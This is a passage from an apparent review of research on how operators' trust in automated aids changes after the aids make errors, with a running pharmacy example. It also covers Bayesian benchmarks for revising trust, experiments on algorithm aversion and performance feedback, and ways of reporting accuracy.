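| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone with eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People without a cue hardly changed their behaviour, even though they could see the storm and the indicator. All four groups with cues inspected significantly more by hand during the storm than before it. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea," worked best, perhaps because it referred to the choice itself. People who received it also had a significantly higher d' during the storm than people without a cue (0.92 versus 0.38), but the differences in the share of correct inspections were not significant.

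The drone's users may have had little chance to learn what the indicator meant, which could explain why it failed when continually updated confidence helped in the icing experiment. Nobody told them whether an automatic inspection had been right, and they saw its result with the photograph for only three seconds. The instructor pilots in the icing experiment flew 28 approaches and could see whether their response to the ice had worked.

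Some of the apparent over-trust may also have been a sensible way to save time. Okamura and Yamada expected an inspection to take 10 seconds automatically and 15 by hand, with 10 seconds of flight between checkpoints. At those speeds, inspecting the first six checkpoints automatically and the other 16 by hand would have taken about 520 seconds, which is over the 510-second limit. The researchers acknowledge that people use automation for reasons other than accuracy, and suggest multiplying P<sub>man</sub> by a factor below one when the operator has other reasons to avoid working by hand, and above one when the operator has reasons to prefer it.

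In the experiment, the system could detect when the automation was worse than people working by hand because the researchers had set the automation's reliability themselves. They had also designed the photographs so that people working by hand would be right more than 75% of the time, and in the storm people were right about 86% of the time. A system in real use would have to estimate the reliability of both the automation (P<sub>auto</sub>) and the person (P<sub>man</sub>). Okamura and Yamada suggest calculating P<sub>auto</sub> from models of the sensors and algorithms, and P<sub>man</sub> from the difficulty of the task and the conditions, or from trial runs.

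For the pharmacy aid, P<sub>auto</sub> could be its confidence in the bottle at hand, so the cues would be only as good as the calibration of that confidence. P<sub>man</sub> would have to come from the pharmacist's record on similar bottles, such as bottles with known contents that the pharmacy mixes in as a test. An average for all pharmacists might not work. If the aid is right on 60% of its low-confidence answers, a message advising against accepting them would help a pharmacist who is right on 80% of those cases and harm one who is right on 55%.

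Later systems also predict how the operator will respond. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes one called Pred-RC, which compares how likely a person is to rely on the automation with and without seeing its confidence, and uses the comparison to decide whether to display it. This could spare operators information that would not change what they do.

Okamura and Yamada tested only over-trust. A cue for under-trust would have to persuade a pharmacist who checks every bottle by eye that the aid would do better on most of them. The cue "This choice might not be a good idea" may be less convincing to that pharmacist, because it would come from the aid he or she already distrusts.

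## Whether seeing errors lowers trust more than it should

People who want to hide single errors from operators believe that operators overreact to them. Many experiments have found that trust falls after an aid makes a mistake, but a mistake is evidence that operators should not ignore, so a fall alone doesn't show an overreaction. To show that trust fell too far, a researcher needs a standard for how far it should have fallen.

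### How far one error should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, provides such a standard. Suppose an operator starts with an estimate p<sub>0</sub> of the aid's accuracy, and holds it as firmly as if it came from S earlier trials. After c correct answers and f failures, the estimate should be:

p = (S·p<sub>0</sub> + c) / (S + c + f)

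*The Belief Update Gate* uses this formula to assess how people revise their beliefs about an AI. If p<sub>0</sub> is 0.93 and S is 10, one failure lowers the estimate to 9.3/11, or about 0.845, and one success raises it to 10.3/11, or about 0.936. The failure moves the estimate about 13 times as far as the success because the operator already expected a correct answer.

A failure moves an estimate p/(1 − p) times as far as a success, whatever the value of S. Making up for one failure therefore takes p/(1 − p) successes, which is about 13 for an operator whose estimate starts at 93% and 4 for one whose estimate starts at 80%. So people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly may be reasoning correctly about a good aid.

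The size of the fall depends heavily on S. For an operator who starts at 93%, the formula gives:

| Weight of the starting estimate (S) | After one failure | After one success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trials | 62% | 95% |
| 10 trials | 85% | 94% |
| 100 trials | 92% | 93% |

Researchers can't tell whether people have overreacted to errors unless they know how firmly those people held their first estimate. A pharmacist who has only heard a salesman praise the aid might reasonably give that opinion the weight of two trials, and lowering the estimate by 31 points would then be correct. The same drop would be a gross overreaction in a colleague who had studied the results of 100 test cases.

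The formula also assumes that the aid's accuracy is fixed, but operators may suspect that the aid has broken down. Suppose a pharmacist thinks there is a 10% chance that the aid is faulty. A working aid is right 99% of the time and a faulty one only 40%, so the pharmacist's overall estimate of its accuracy is again about 93%. Because a working aid rarely errs and a faulty one often does, a single failure raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 87% and lowers the estimate to about 48%. This was the right way to think about the Royal Majesty's receiver, which got every position wrong after it lost the satellites.

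### What people expect at the start

In the experiments with photographs of soldiers, students expected an automated aid to make about 14 errors in 200 slides (93% accuracy) and a human aid to make about 46 (77%). If both estimates have a weight of 10 trials, one failure should lower them to 85% and 70%. The automated aid loses slightly more but stays ahead. Under the formula, if the weights and records are equal, the aid with the lower initial estimate never overtakes the other. High expectations can therefore explain a steeper fall in trust, but not why anyone would end up trusting the machine less than a person with the same record.

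Seeing automation make errors may lower trust more than it should. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, report three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but they were more likely to disuse the automated aids. The researchers explained the discrepancy by assuming that people have a "perfect automation" schema, a belief that automation should not make mistakes.

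Such a belief could work like the pharmacist's suspicion of a fault. Someone who thinks that a machine either works or doesn't will take one error as a sign that it doesn't, while everyone expects people to make occasional mistakes. That inference is sound for a pocket calculator, but not for a program that searches photographs for soldiers, which makes some errors even when it is working normally.

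### Trust measured after every answer

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust in an automated aid after every trial of a memory task. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, chose which of two pictures they had seen before. They answered alone, saw the aid's recommendation and answered again. After learning whether their final answer was right, they rated their trust in the aid, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

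| First answer | Aid's answer | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

In trials with the same first and final answers, a failure moved trust 2.6 to 3.1 times as far as a success. But for someone who knew the aid's accuracy and followed the formula, the ratio would be 2.3 with the 70% aid, 4 with the 80% aid and 9 with the 90% aid. The larger effect of failures is therefore not evidence of excess distrust. If anything, people with the better aids may have reacted too little to failures compared with successes.

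This comparison treats a trust rating as an estimate of accuracy, which it may not be. After the last trial, trust averaged 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. Compared with the aids' accuracy, these ratings are all too low. But a coin toss would be right half the time in this task. On a scale where 0 is no better than a coin toss and 100 is perfect, the aids would score 40, 60 and 80, and the ratings are all too high. The ratings don't show which interpretation is correct, because the ends of the trust scale were labelled only "I don't trust it at all" and "I trust it completely".

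One result departs from the formula under any interpretation. When people's first answer was right and the aid was wrong, they lost more trust if they followed the aid (5.0 points) than if they stuck to their own answer (3.7 points), although the aid had made the same kind of error in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, judging a decision by its outcome. Part of the difference could have another explanation, since people are more likely to follow an aid when they trust it more, and an error lowers a higher estimate by more. But this would explain the whole difference only if trust had been about a third higher on the trials where people followed the aid.

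Outcome also affected trust in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, which modelled its task on a pharmacy where an aid checks each bottle after the pharmacist fills it. Thirty-five students did 60 trials in which they mentally rotated shapes, and an imperfect aid then responded to their answers. Trust fell most when the aid confirmed a wrong answer, and these trials also had the worst final results.

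The formula counts all the aid's errors equally, but misses are worse for a pharmacy than false alarms. An operator who rates the aid by its usefulness as a safety check should therefore lower that rating more after a miss. The larger fall in trust could be reasonable on those grounds even if it is more than the aid's accuracy justifies.

### First failures and what they are good for

Early failures are often said to do lasting damage to trust. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid diagnosed the system's faults, and the students could check each diagnosis against readings such as tank levels and flow rates. The researchers told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should always check its diagnoses. Half the students received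 a wrong diagnosis at the start, and all of them received one at the end, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses.

Trust fell sharply after a first failure and less after a second. The researchers estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. The formula gives about the same number for someone who starts with an estimate of about 95%, which is a reasonable starting point for an aid described as highly reliable. The smaller second fall also fits the formula. If an operator starts with an estimate of 93% and gives that estimate the weight of 10 trials, a failure on the first case should lower it by 8.5 points, and another failure 20 correct answers later should lower it by only about 3.

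The students who first saw the aid fail after 20 correct diagnoses are harder to reconcile with the formula, because their trust ended slightly below where it had started. An aid that has been right 20 times out of 21 has been about 95% accurate, so anyone whose initial estimate was lower should have raised it. These students seem to have given the latest event too much weight. But the difference was slight, the students again rated their trust rather than the aid's accuracy, and the experiment stopped at that point, so nobody knows how quickly their trust would have recovered.

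Seeing the aid fail early also made the students more careful. Those who had seen it fail looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for the others, and they kept checking this carefully as their trust recovered. At the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. Here the loss of trust went with better decisions. If the researchers had hidden the early failure, more students would probably have accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end.

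### Beliefs that hardly move

Other research suggests that trust changes slowly. In an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992, people ran a simulated pasteurization plant whose pump failed on two of 60 trials. According to Yang and colleagues, trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell a lot after each fault. Lee (1992) reports in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that a fault affected trust over several trials, even after the fault had passed, which researchers call inertia.

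Quick reactions and slow learning can occur in the same person. In three experiments on classifying ships, an automated adviser's accuracy changed without warning, and after each case students estimated how likely it was to be right next time. On average, their estimates moved towards the true figure, but they lagged behind it and never quite reached it. The most recent result nevertheless had a large effect. A simple model of such learning is:

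new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With a constant α, the thousandth failure affects people's estimates as much as the first. That is a fault if the aid's accuracy is stable, but an advantage if it may change. The model that best fitted the 240 students' estimates had a slow rate for normal use and a fast one for large surprises. If an operator expects an aid to be right 93% of the time, a failure is much more surprising than a success, so it is more likely to trigger the fast rate. People who otherwise learn too slowly could therefore overreact to single errors.

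In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared people's beliefs directly with the formula. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on ten trials each of checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The AI was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks. After each trial, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

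The researchers also worked out the unknown S by asking participants, before each task, what their estimate would be if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 70%, and expects to move to 73% after a success and 63% after a failure, must be giving the first estimate the weight of nine trials. This let the researchers compare most participants' later estimates with a benchmark based on their own starting beliefs.

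On average, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark required. *The Belief Update Gate* later reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found that this average is misleading, because the reported belief did not change at all in 67.3% of them. When it did change, it moved about 95% as far as it should have, although selecting only those trials favours large changes.

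Participants may change their minds without changing their reports. If a participant's estimate is 93% and carries the weight of ten trials, one success should raise it by only 0.6 points, and a person who thinks in steps of five will leave the answer as it is. Moving a slider also takes more effort than leaving it alone. But rounding is unlikely to explain everything. Participants whose reports never moved during the 30 trials were off by an average of about 30 points at both the start and the end of a task. For the others, the average error fell from about 31 points to 21.

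These results are evidence against a general tendency to overreact, but they don't rule out a special sensitivity to failure, because they average reactions to successes and failures together. The reanalysis hints at such a sensitivity, since reports were somewhat less likely to change after a success than after an equally surprising failure. However, this could also be because people whose estimates are already near the top of the scale have little room to raise them.

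Distrust can also carry over from one task to another. Biswas and colleagues found that participants whose belief in the AI was 10 points lower at the end of one task began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points lower. Someone who had just watched the AI fail at grammar would expect too little of it on pictures, where it was right 90% of the time. The researchers regard a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict, because participants were using the same AI and could not know that its skill in one task was unrelated to its skill in another. But whether or not their reasoning was at fault, the carryover led them to underestimate the AI, and separate records for each task would help to prevent that.

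### Whether people forgive humans more readily

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the best-known term for undue distrust, "algorithm aversion", in 2015. In their experiments, people chose to tie their pay to either an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

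These experiments have a benchmark for people's choices, because the algorithm was the better forecaster and choosing the human cost people money on average. They don't have one for people's beliefs about the algorithm. Someone might choose the human because they lowered their estimate of the algorithm too far, or because they lowered it correctly but still thought too highly of the human. They might also have wanted to stay in control, as the soldier experiments suggested. Biswas and colleagues describe algorithm aversion as a loss of trust beyond what Bayes' rule would justify, yet participants in their own experiment adjusted their estimates too little on average. One possible explanation is that people choosing once between two forecasters use the errors as a reason to reject one, while people who estimate an AI's accuracy after every trial also have to pay attention to its successes.

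A visible error can damage trust in a human too, even when it does no harm. This is a reason for caution about the name's other suggestion, that people are harder on machines than on each other. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course, then either found the mistake in a rule book or had an AI assistant point it out. Every schedule was correct in the end, but people trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to use the adviser again.

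Trust in the AI did not rise after it caught the mistake. Kim and colleagues see this as a sign that people still hold the human responsible. Any increase may also have been too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably, since one success should add less than a point on a 100-point scale for someone who already expects an AI to be right 93% of the time. Because the AI never made an error, the study did not test whether people would have judged it more harshly than the adviser. Trust in the adviser fell, but the study had no benchmark for how far it should have fallen, so it does not show that the drop was too large.

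### Errors on easy cases

Dzindolet and colleagues had explained the results of their Study 2 with the same claim that underlies the advice to hide obvious errors. Two experiments from 2006 tested that claim by having participants search for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets either on trials that people find easy or on ones they find difficult. In the second, it made errors either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones, and the errors were either misses or false alarms.

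In both experiments, people who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult ones. They also became more willing to report a target on weak evidence, and they performed worse overall than people whose aid failed only on difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

This is better evidence of excess distrust than a fall in ratings, because the distrust made results worse. In the first experiment, the distrust was also misplaced, because the aid missed targets only on easy trials and people most needed its help on the difficult ones. The distrust may still have been reasonable, since participants had to guess from the easy trials how the aid would do on the difficult ones. Whether it was depends on what they had reason to believe about the aid.

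An easy error is strong evidence of weakness if the aid finds the same cases easy as people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a pharmacist's bottles are easy to check, and that there is a 90% chance that the aid is a good one, with 10% errors overall, and a 10% chance that it is a poor one, with 40%. How the errors divide between easy and difficult bottles makes a great difference:

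| | Errors of a good aid (easy, difficult) | Errors of a poor aid (easy, difficult) | Expected accuracy on difficult bottles before an easy error | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid and people find the same bottles easy | 1%, 19% | 20%, 60% | 77% | 53% |
| Aid finds all bottles equally hard | 10%, 10% | 40%, 40% | 87% | 81% |

In the first row, an easy error is 20 times as likely to come from a poor aid as from a good one, so the pharmacist should lose a great deal of confidence. In the second, it is only four times as likely, so the pharmacist should lose much less. People who judge a machine as they would a colleague assume that the first row applies. A human checker who can't tell blue tablets from white ones probably can't read a worn code either, but a camera that makes an error because of a reflection may still read the code well.

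An error on an easy case is a reason to stop relying on the aid for easy cases, which the pharmacist can check without help, even if it isn't evidence about how the aid handles difficult ones. It can also be the first sign of a breakdown. If the aid passes white tablets as blue, the pharmacist can test the camera on a few bottles with known contents. If the aid also gets those colours wrong, the camera is probably faulty, and the pharmacist should check every bottle by eye until someone repairs it.

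## Whether feedback leads people to rely on the better decision-maker

A loss of trust does harm only if it leads people to worse decisions, so performance feedback should be judged by whether it moves people towards relying on whichever is better at the task, the aid or themselves. Trust ratings are a poor guide to this. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and found that few measured what people did after an AI made mistakes. In one that did, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. The accuracy of the person and aid together is better evidence, but it can rise either because people have learned to tell good advice from bad or because they accept more advice that happens to be right (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026).

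### A better aid and a worse one

Wiczorek and Meyer tested feedback with one aid that was better than its users and one that was worse. They gave 80 students in Tel Aviv a simulated quality-control job. Each picture showed bars whose length indicated whether a product was intact or faulty, and the student had up to 20 seconds to pass or reject the product. Half the products were faulty. Students earned points towards a lottery for right decisions and lost points for wrong ones.

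Working alone, the students had an average d' of 1.79. Half of them then judged 200 products with an aid that had a d' of 2.6 and was right 90% of the time. The other half had an aid with a d' of 1.05, which was right 70% of the time. In each half, 20 students learned after every decision whether they had been right, and 20 did not. The error counts below are approximate, and assume equal numbers of misses and false alarms:

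| Who decided | d' | Errors in 200 products |
|---|---|---|
| Better aid alone | 2.60 | 20 |
| Student and better aid, with feedback | 2.48 | 21 |
| Student and better aid, without feedback | 2.00 | 32 |
| Student alone | 1.79 | 37 |
| Student and worse aid, with feedback | 1.61 | 42 |
| Student and worse aid, without feedback | 1.60 | 42 |
| Worse aid alone | 1.05 | 60 |

Feedback eliminated most of the disuse of the better aid, although students would still have done slightly better by always following it. Feedback did not help the students with the worse aid, who did worse with it than they had alone.

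Trust ratings alone would not have shown the benefit of feedback. The paper's abstract lists trust among the things feedback increased, but its results show no effect of feedback on trust. On a five-point scale, trust in the better aid averaged 3.4 with feedback and 3.3 without, and trust in the worse aid averaged 2.1 with feedback and 2.4 without. Feedback did raise students' confidence in the decisions they made with an aid.

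All four groups had also received feedback during training, on 60 products without the aid and 80 with it. The experiment therefore compares continued feedback with feedback that stops after training. Students in the second group already had some evidence of how good their aid was, so people who never receive feedback might use a good aid even less.

Students' confidence did not predict how far they followed the aid, and students with the worse aid followed it to some extent although they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. These results count against the idea that people simply weigh their trust in an aid against their self-confidence. The researchers suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they accept some of its advice out of a sense of partnership and contribute something themselves even when leaving the job to the aid would work better.

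They also argue that students should have ignored the worse aid, but this is too strict. If its errors were independent of the students' own, the best policy was to give its advice a little weight. Students could have lowered their threshold for rejecting a product slightly when the aid advised rejection, and raised it slightly when it did not. If they still judged the bars as well as before, they would have been right about 84% of the time, compared with 81% alone. The ideal shift is about 0.5 standard deviations in each direction. With feedback, students shifted their thresholds by 0.6 and 0.5, yet they were right only about 79% of the time.

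This rough calculation suggests that if the students with the worse aid followed it too often, they did so only slightly. More likely, they looked at the bars less carefully once they had help, applied their thresholds inconsistently, or were tired by then. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research in which people used flawed aids to save mental effort, and could do worse with an aid than without one if it was right less than about 70% to 75% of the time. Feedback can correct people's mistaken opinions of an aid, but it may not make them examine the information more carefully.

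### Aids that improve or deteriorate

Reliability never changed in that experiment, but it did in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025). In this study, 80 online workers used an aid to judge whether each of 300 images contained more blue or more orange. The aid's reliability changed by ten percentage points every 50 images, rising from 50% to 100% for one group and falling from 100% to 50% for the other. Everyone saw the correct answer after each image and rated their trust after every tenth image.

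Trust did not follow reliability in either group. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even though it ended up no better than chance while the other group's aid became perfect. Participants' results did follow reliability, which Holland and Neyedli take as a sign that people kept relying on the aid.

People can get better results with a more reliable aid even if they never adjust their reliance, so the improvement isn't evidence that they did. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time alone and adopts the aid's answer in half of all disagreements, whatever its record. They will be right 85% of the time with a perfect aid and 60% of the time with a coin-toss aid.

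The study also had no group without feedback, so its results can only be compared with earlier experiments. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues) used a similar task without feedback, and trust declined whether the aid was getting better or worse. Holland and Neyedli infer that feedback steadied trust in their own study. But trust was just as steady in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), where nobody received feedback, so feedback isn't needed to explain the steadiness. The 2024 participants also answered once before seeing the advice, which may have affected their trust, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of feedback.

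The 2024 study measured behaviour directly, as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer. This share tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it deteriorated, although neither trend was significant by itself. Even without feedback or any knowledge of the aid, people may have produced this pattern by switching whenever they felt unsure. Someone who disagrees with a perfect aid is always wrong and probably often felt unsure, whereas someone who disagrees with an aid no better than a coin toss is often right and has better reason to keep their own answer.

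### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

AI systems that argue for their answers are harder to judge than an aid that says "blue" or "orange". *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones and colleagues, reports four experiments on them. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since retired. Helpful advisers argued for the right answer in the first four conversations, and unhelpful ones for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it won them over:

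| Fifth question | Feedback | After a helpful record | After an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant sure and right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant sure and right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

An adviser's record made a significant difference only when participants received feedback. The apparent preference for unhelpful advisers in the last row could easily be due to chance. The third experiment is the strongest because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 participants to receive feedback or not, while the first two experiments took place at different times.

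On that question, however, the participant was right and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, so 67% of the people who had seen a perfect record gave up a correct belief. It was reasonable to trust an adviser that had been right four times out of four, but feedback on its past answers did not help people anticipate its first wrong one.

People also relied on bad advisers more than their ratings would suggest. In the first experiment, participants rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet it persuaded 61% of them when they were unsure of the answer. They could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

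Reliance was high from the start and fell when people saw evidence of error, although Jones and colleagues had expected advisers to earn trust gradually. In the first experiment, when an adviser that was right half the time disagreed with people, they followed it 77% of the time in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. In the last experiment, where everyone received feedback, people followed GPT-5, a newer model, in 83% of their first disagreements with it, and human advisers in 50%. After GPT-5 had shown a good record, they followed it in 90% of disagreements, which was not a significant increase.

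*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found high expectations of AI. On average, people who had received no feedback expected other people to answer more trivia questions correctly than they would themselves, and AI to answer many more than other people. Such expectations would help explain why failures changed people's reliance more than successes did.

### Outcomes compared with explanations

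Designers who can't show operators whether the automation was right often explain its reasoning instead. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after meeting at a speed-dating event, then revised their estimates after seeing those of an AI that was about 79% accurate. Some saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple. Some learned the actual outcome after each couple.

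The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

WoA = (initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − AI's estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and moves to 60% has a weight of 0.5. The weight is above 1 if they move past the AI's estimate and below 0 if they move away from it.

Feedback increased the weight people gave to advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. But it improved the accuracy of their estimates by only about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment, and not significantly in the second. Neither kind of explanation reliably changed the weight people gave to advice or made their estimates more accurate.

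One reason is that feedback pushed people to extremes. The share of estimates that went beyond the AI's rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from the AI's rose from 3% to 7%. The form of the feedback may have encouraged this, because the AI gave a probability but the outcome was always yes or no. A person who saw a "yes" after the AI had estimated 70% might conclude that 100% would have been a better answer. When following the AI had made their estimate worse, people also gave its next advice less weight, and their next estimates tended to be worse.

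Other research also suggests that explanations are a poor substitute for feedback on outcomes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) provides further evidence that explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further.

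### Why the results conflict

Feedback reduced disuse in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, although it did not help the students who had the worse aid. It reduced misuse in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but seemed to reduce neither disuse nor misuse in Holland and Neyedli's.

The size of the accuracy gap might explain this, since a large difference is easier to notice. It probably explains why Jones and colleagues' participants learned so fast, since their adviser was wrong four times out of four. It does not explain why feedback helped only one of Wiczorek and Meyer's groups, because the gaps were similar in size. The better aid was about 9 percentage points more accurate than the students, and the worse aid was about 11 points less accurate.

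The two groups also had about equally clear evidence of which decision-maker was better. If the errors were independent, students with the better aid would have disagreed with it on about 50 of the 200 products, and the aid would have been right in two-thirds of those cases. Students with the worse aid would have disagreed with it on about 75 products and been right themselves in nearly two-thirds of them, so if anything they would have had more opportunity to learn.

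The type of task matters more, because people can resist bad advice only if they have something better to rely on. Jones and colleagues chose questions that participants answered correctly only about half the time. After four wrong answers, each followed by feedback, the unhelpful adviser still persuaded 61% of people who were unsure, but only 21% of people who were sure and right. These figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough. Feedback also taught people to discount an adviser that stated an answer without discussing it. When such an adviser contradicted a correct belief, it persuaded 25% of people after a good record and 6% after a bad one.

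Changing reliability makes learning harder, because a small decline is hard to tell from chance in a short run of cases. But Holland and Neyedli's aids went from no errors in 50 cases to about 25 errors in 50, or the reverse, a change that should be obvious to anyone paying attention. In the ship-classification experiments described earlier, people's estimates of a changing adviser's accuracy lagged behind its true accuracy but moved towards it. Changing reliability can therefore explain slow learning better than it can explain a complete failure to learn.

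A simpler explanation is that Holland and Neyedli asked participants about trust but did not measure reliance. Participants may have changed how often they followed the aid without changing their trust ratings. In Wiczorek and Meyer's study, feedback likewise changed students' decisions but not their trust. People's reported beliefs about an AI's accuracy often don't change either, which is another reason to measure their choices.

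If that study is not counted as a test of reliance, the remaining results are fairly consistent. Feedback tends to correct whichever mistake people start with. Wiczorek and Meyer's students used the better aid too little at first, and feedback led them to use it more. In the soldier-detection studies, feedback likewise reduced disuse but did not end it. Jones and colleagues' participants started by following almost any AI adviser and became more selective with feedback. The worse aid in Wiczorek and Meyer's study is an exception, perhaps because misjudging the aid was not the students' main problem.

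### When the truth comes late or never

All these forms of feedback require someone to know the right answer. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask an AI about things they don't know. The results of dietary or career advice may take years to appear, a failed job application has many possible causes, and some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer.

If the correct answer isn't known until months later, operators can consult the log described earlier, which shows the aid's answers beside their own, instead of relying on memory. The display should also show how many cases are still open, because the first to be resolved may not be typical. A bank, for instance, learns whether approved borrowers repay but not whether rejected ones would have, so its record provides little evidence about loans that the aid wrongly advised against.

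The organization can also create cases with known answers, like the pharmacy's test bottles. If the aid is right on 45 of 50 test bottles, its accuracy is probably within about eight points of 90%, provided the test bottles resemble the real ones. This estimate is precise enough to tell a good aid from a poor one, but not to detect a small decline.

Telling people how the aid performed in earlier tests helps somewhat. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people did better when they knew an AI's accuracy than when they had to judge it by watching the AI. But people who knew the AI was right 90% of the time were still right only 65% of the time, because they often ignored it.

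In three experiments, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people who received no information about a model's performance judged it by how often it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident (*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*). This changed once they saw figures for its overall performance.

Agreement is a reasonable clue in some conditions. In a task with two possible answers, if an aid is right with probability a, a person with probability h, and their errors are independent, then:

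agreement = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

If their errors are independent, a pharmacist who is right 80% of the time should agree with a 90% accurate aid on 74% of bottles and with a 70% accurate aid on 62%. If test bottles have established the pharmacist's accuracy, the display could use the rate of agreement to estimate the aid's accuracy. But if the 90% accurate aid made 20 errors on 200 bottles and the pharmacist made all the same errors, they would agree on 180 bottles, and this calculation would put the aid's accuracy at an impossible 117%. A smaller overlap in their errors could produce a believable estimate that was still too high.

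People also learn little about an aid's accuracy from its agreement with them if they are often wrong when they feel sure. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. On such questions, a person would agree 54% of the time with an aid that is 90% accurate and 50% of the time with a coin toss.

Feedback can improve people's sense of when they are right. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants judged which of two texts a person had written. When they felt most certain, those without feedback were right less than half the time, while those with feedback did much better.

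An AI's own confidence might partly replace such feedback. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether white blood cells in images were cancerous. They first practiced with the true answers, then saw an AI's prediction after each judgment instead, and finally worked alone. The AI was 94% accurate, but one group saw probabilities that understated this, another saw well-calibrated ones, and a third saw only the AI's answers. Only the group that saw the understated probabilities became better at matching their confidence to their own accuracy.

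These novices probably learned from the cautious figures to be less certain in general, which suited them because they were right only about 70% of the time. All three groups improved about equally at classifying the cells. A designer could therefore use cautious figures in training, but an operator deciding whether to follow the AI needs accurate figures about it.

When nobody will tell operators whether the automation was right, the display can help most by making each answer easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely enable people and AI to do better together than either alone, and that they help when people can use them to verify the AI's answer. A pharmacy aid could show a close-up of the code stamped on the tablet beside the code the prescribed drug should carry. The pharmacist could then compare the two and reject a wrong bottle without knowing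 how often the aid is right.

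## Which accuracy figures and wording mislead operators least

Operators who do find out how often an aid has been right learn it from particular figures in particular words. The same record supports several true statements, and people act differently on them. Suppose the pharmacy aid checks 1,000 bottles, 100 of which are wrong. It flags 90% of the wrong bottles, which is its hit rate, and stays silent on 90% of the right ones, which is its correct-rejection rate:

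| | Bottle is wrong | Bottle is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid flags it | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| The aid clears it | 10 | 810 | 820 |

The supplier can truthfully call this aid 90% accurate, although only 90 of its 180 alarms are true. That share, 50%, is the aid's positive predictive value. Its negative predictive value, the share of all-clears that are right, is 98.8% (810 of 820).

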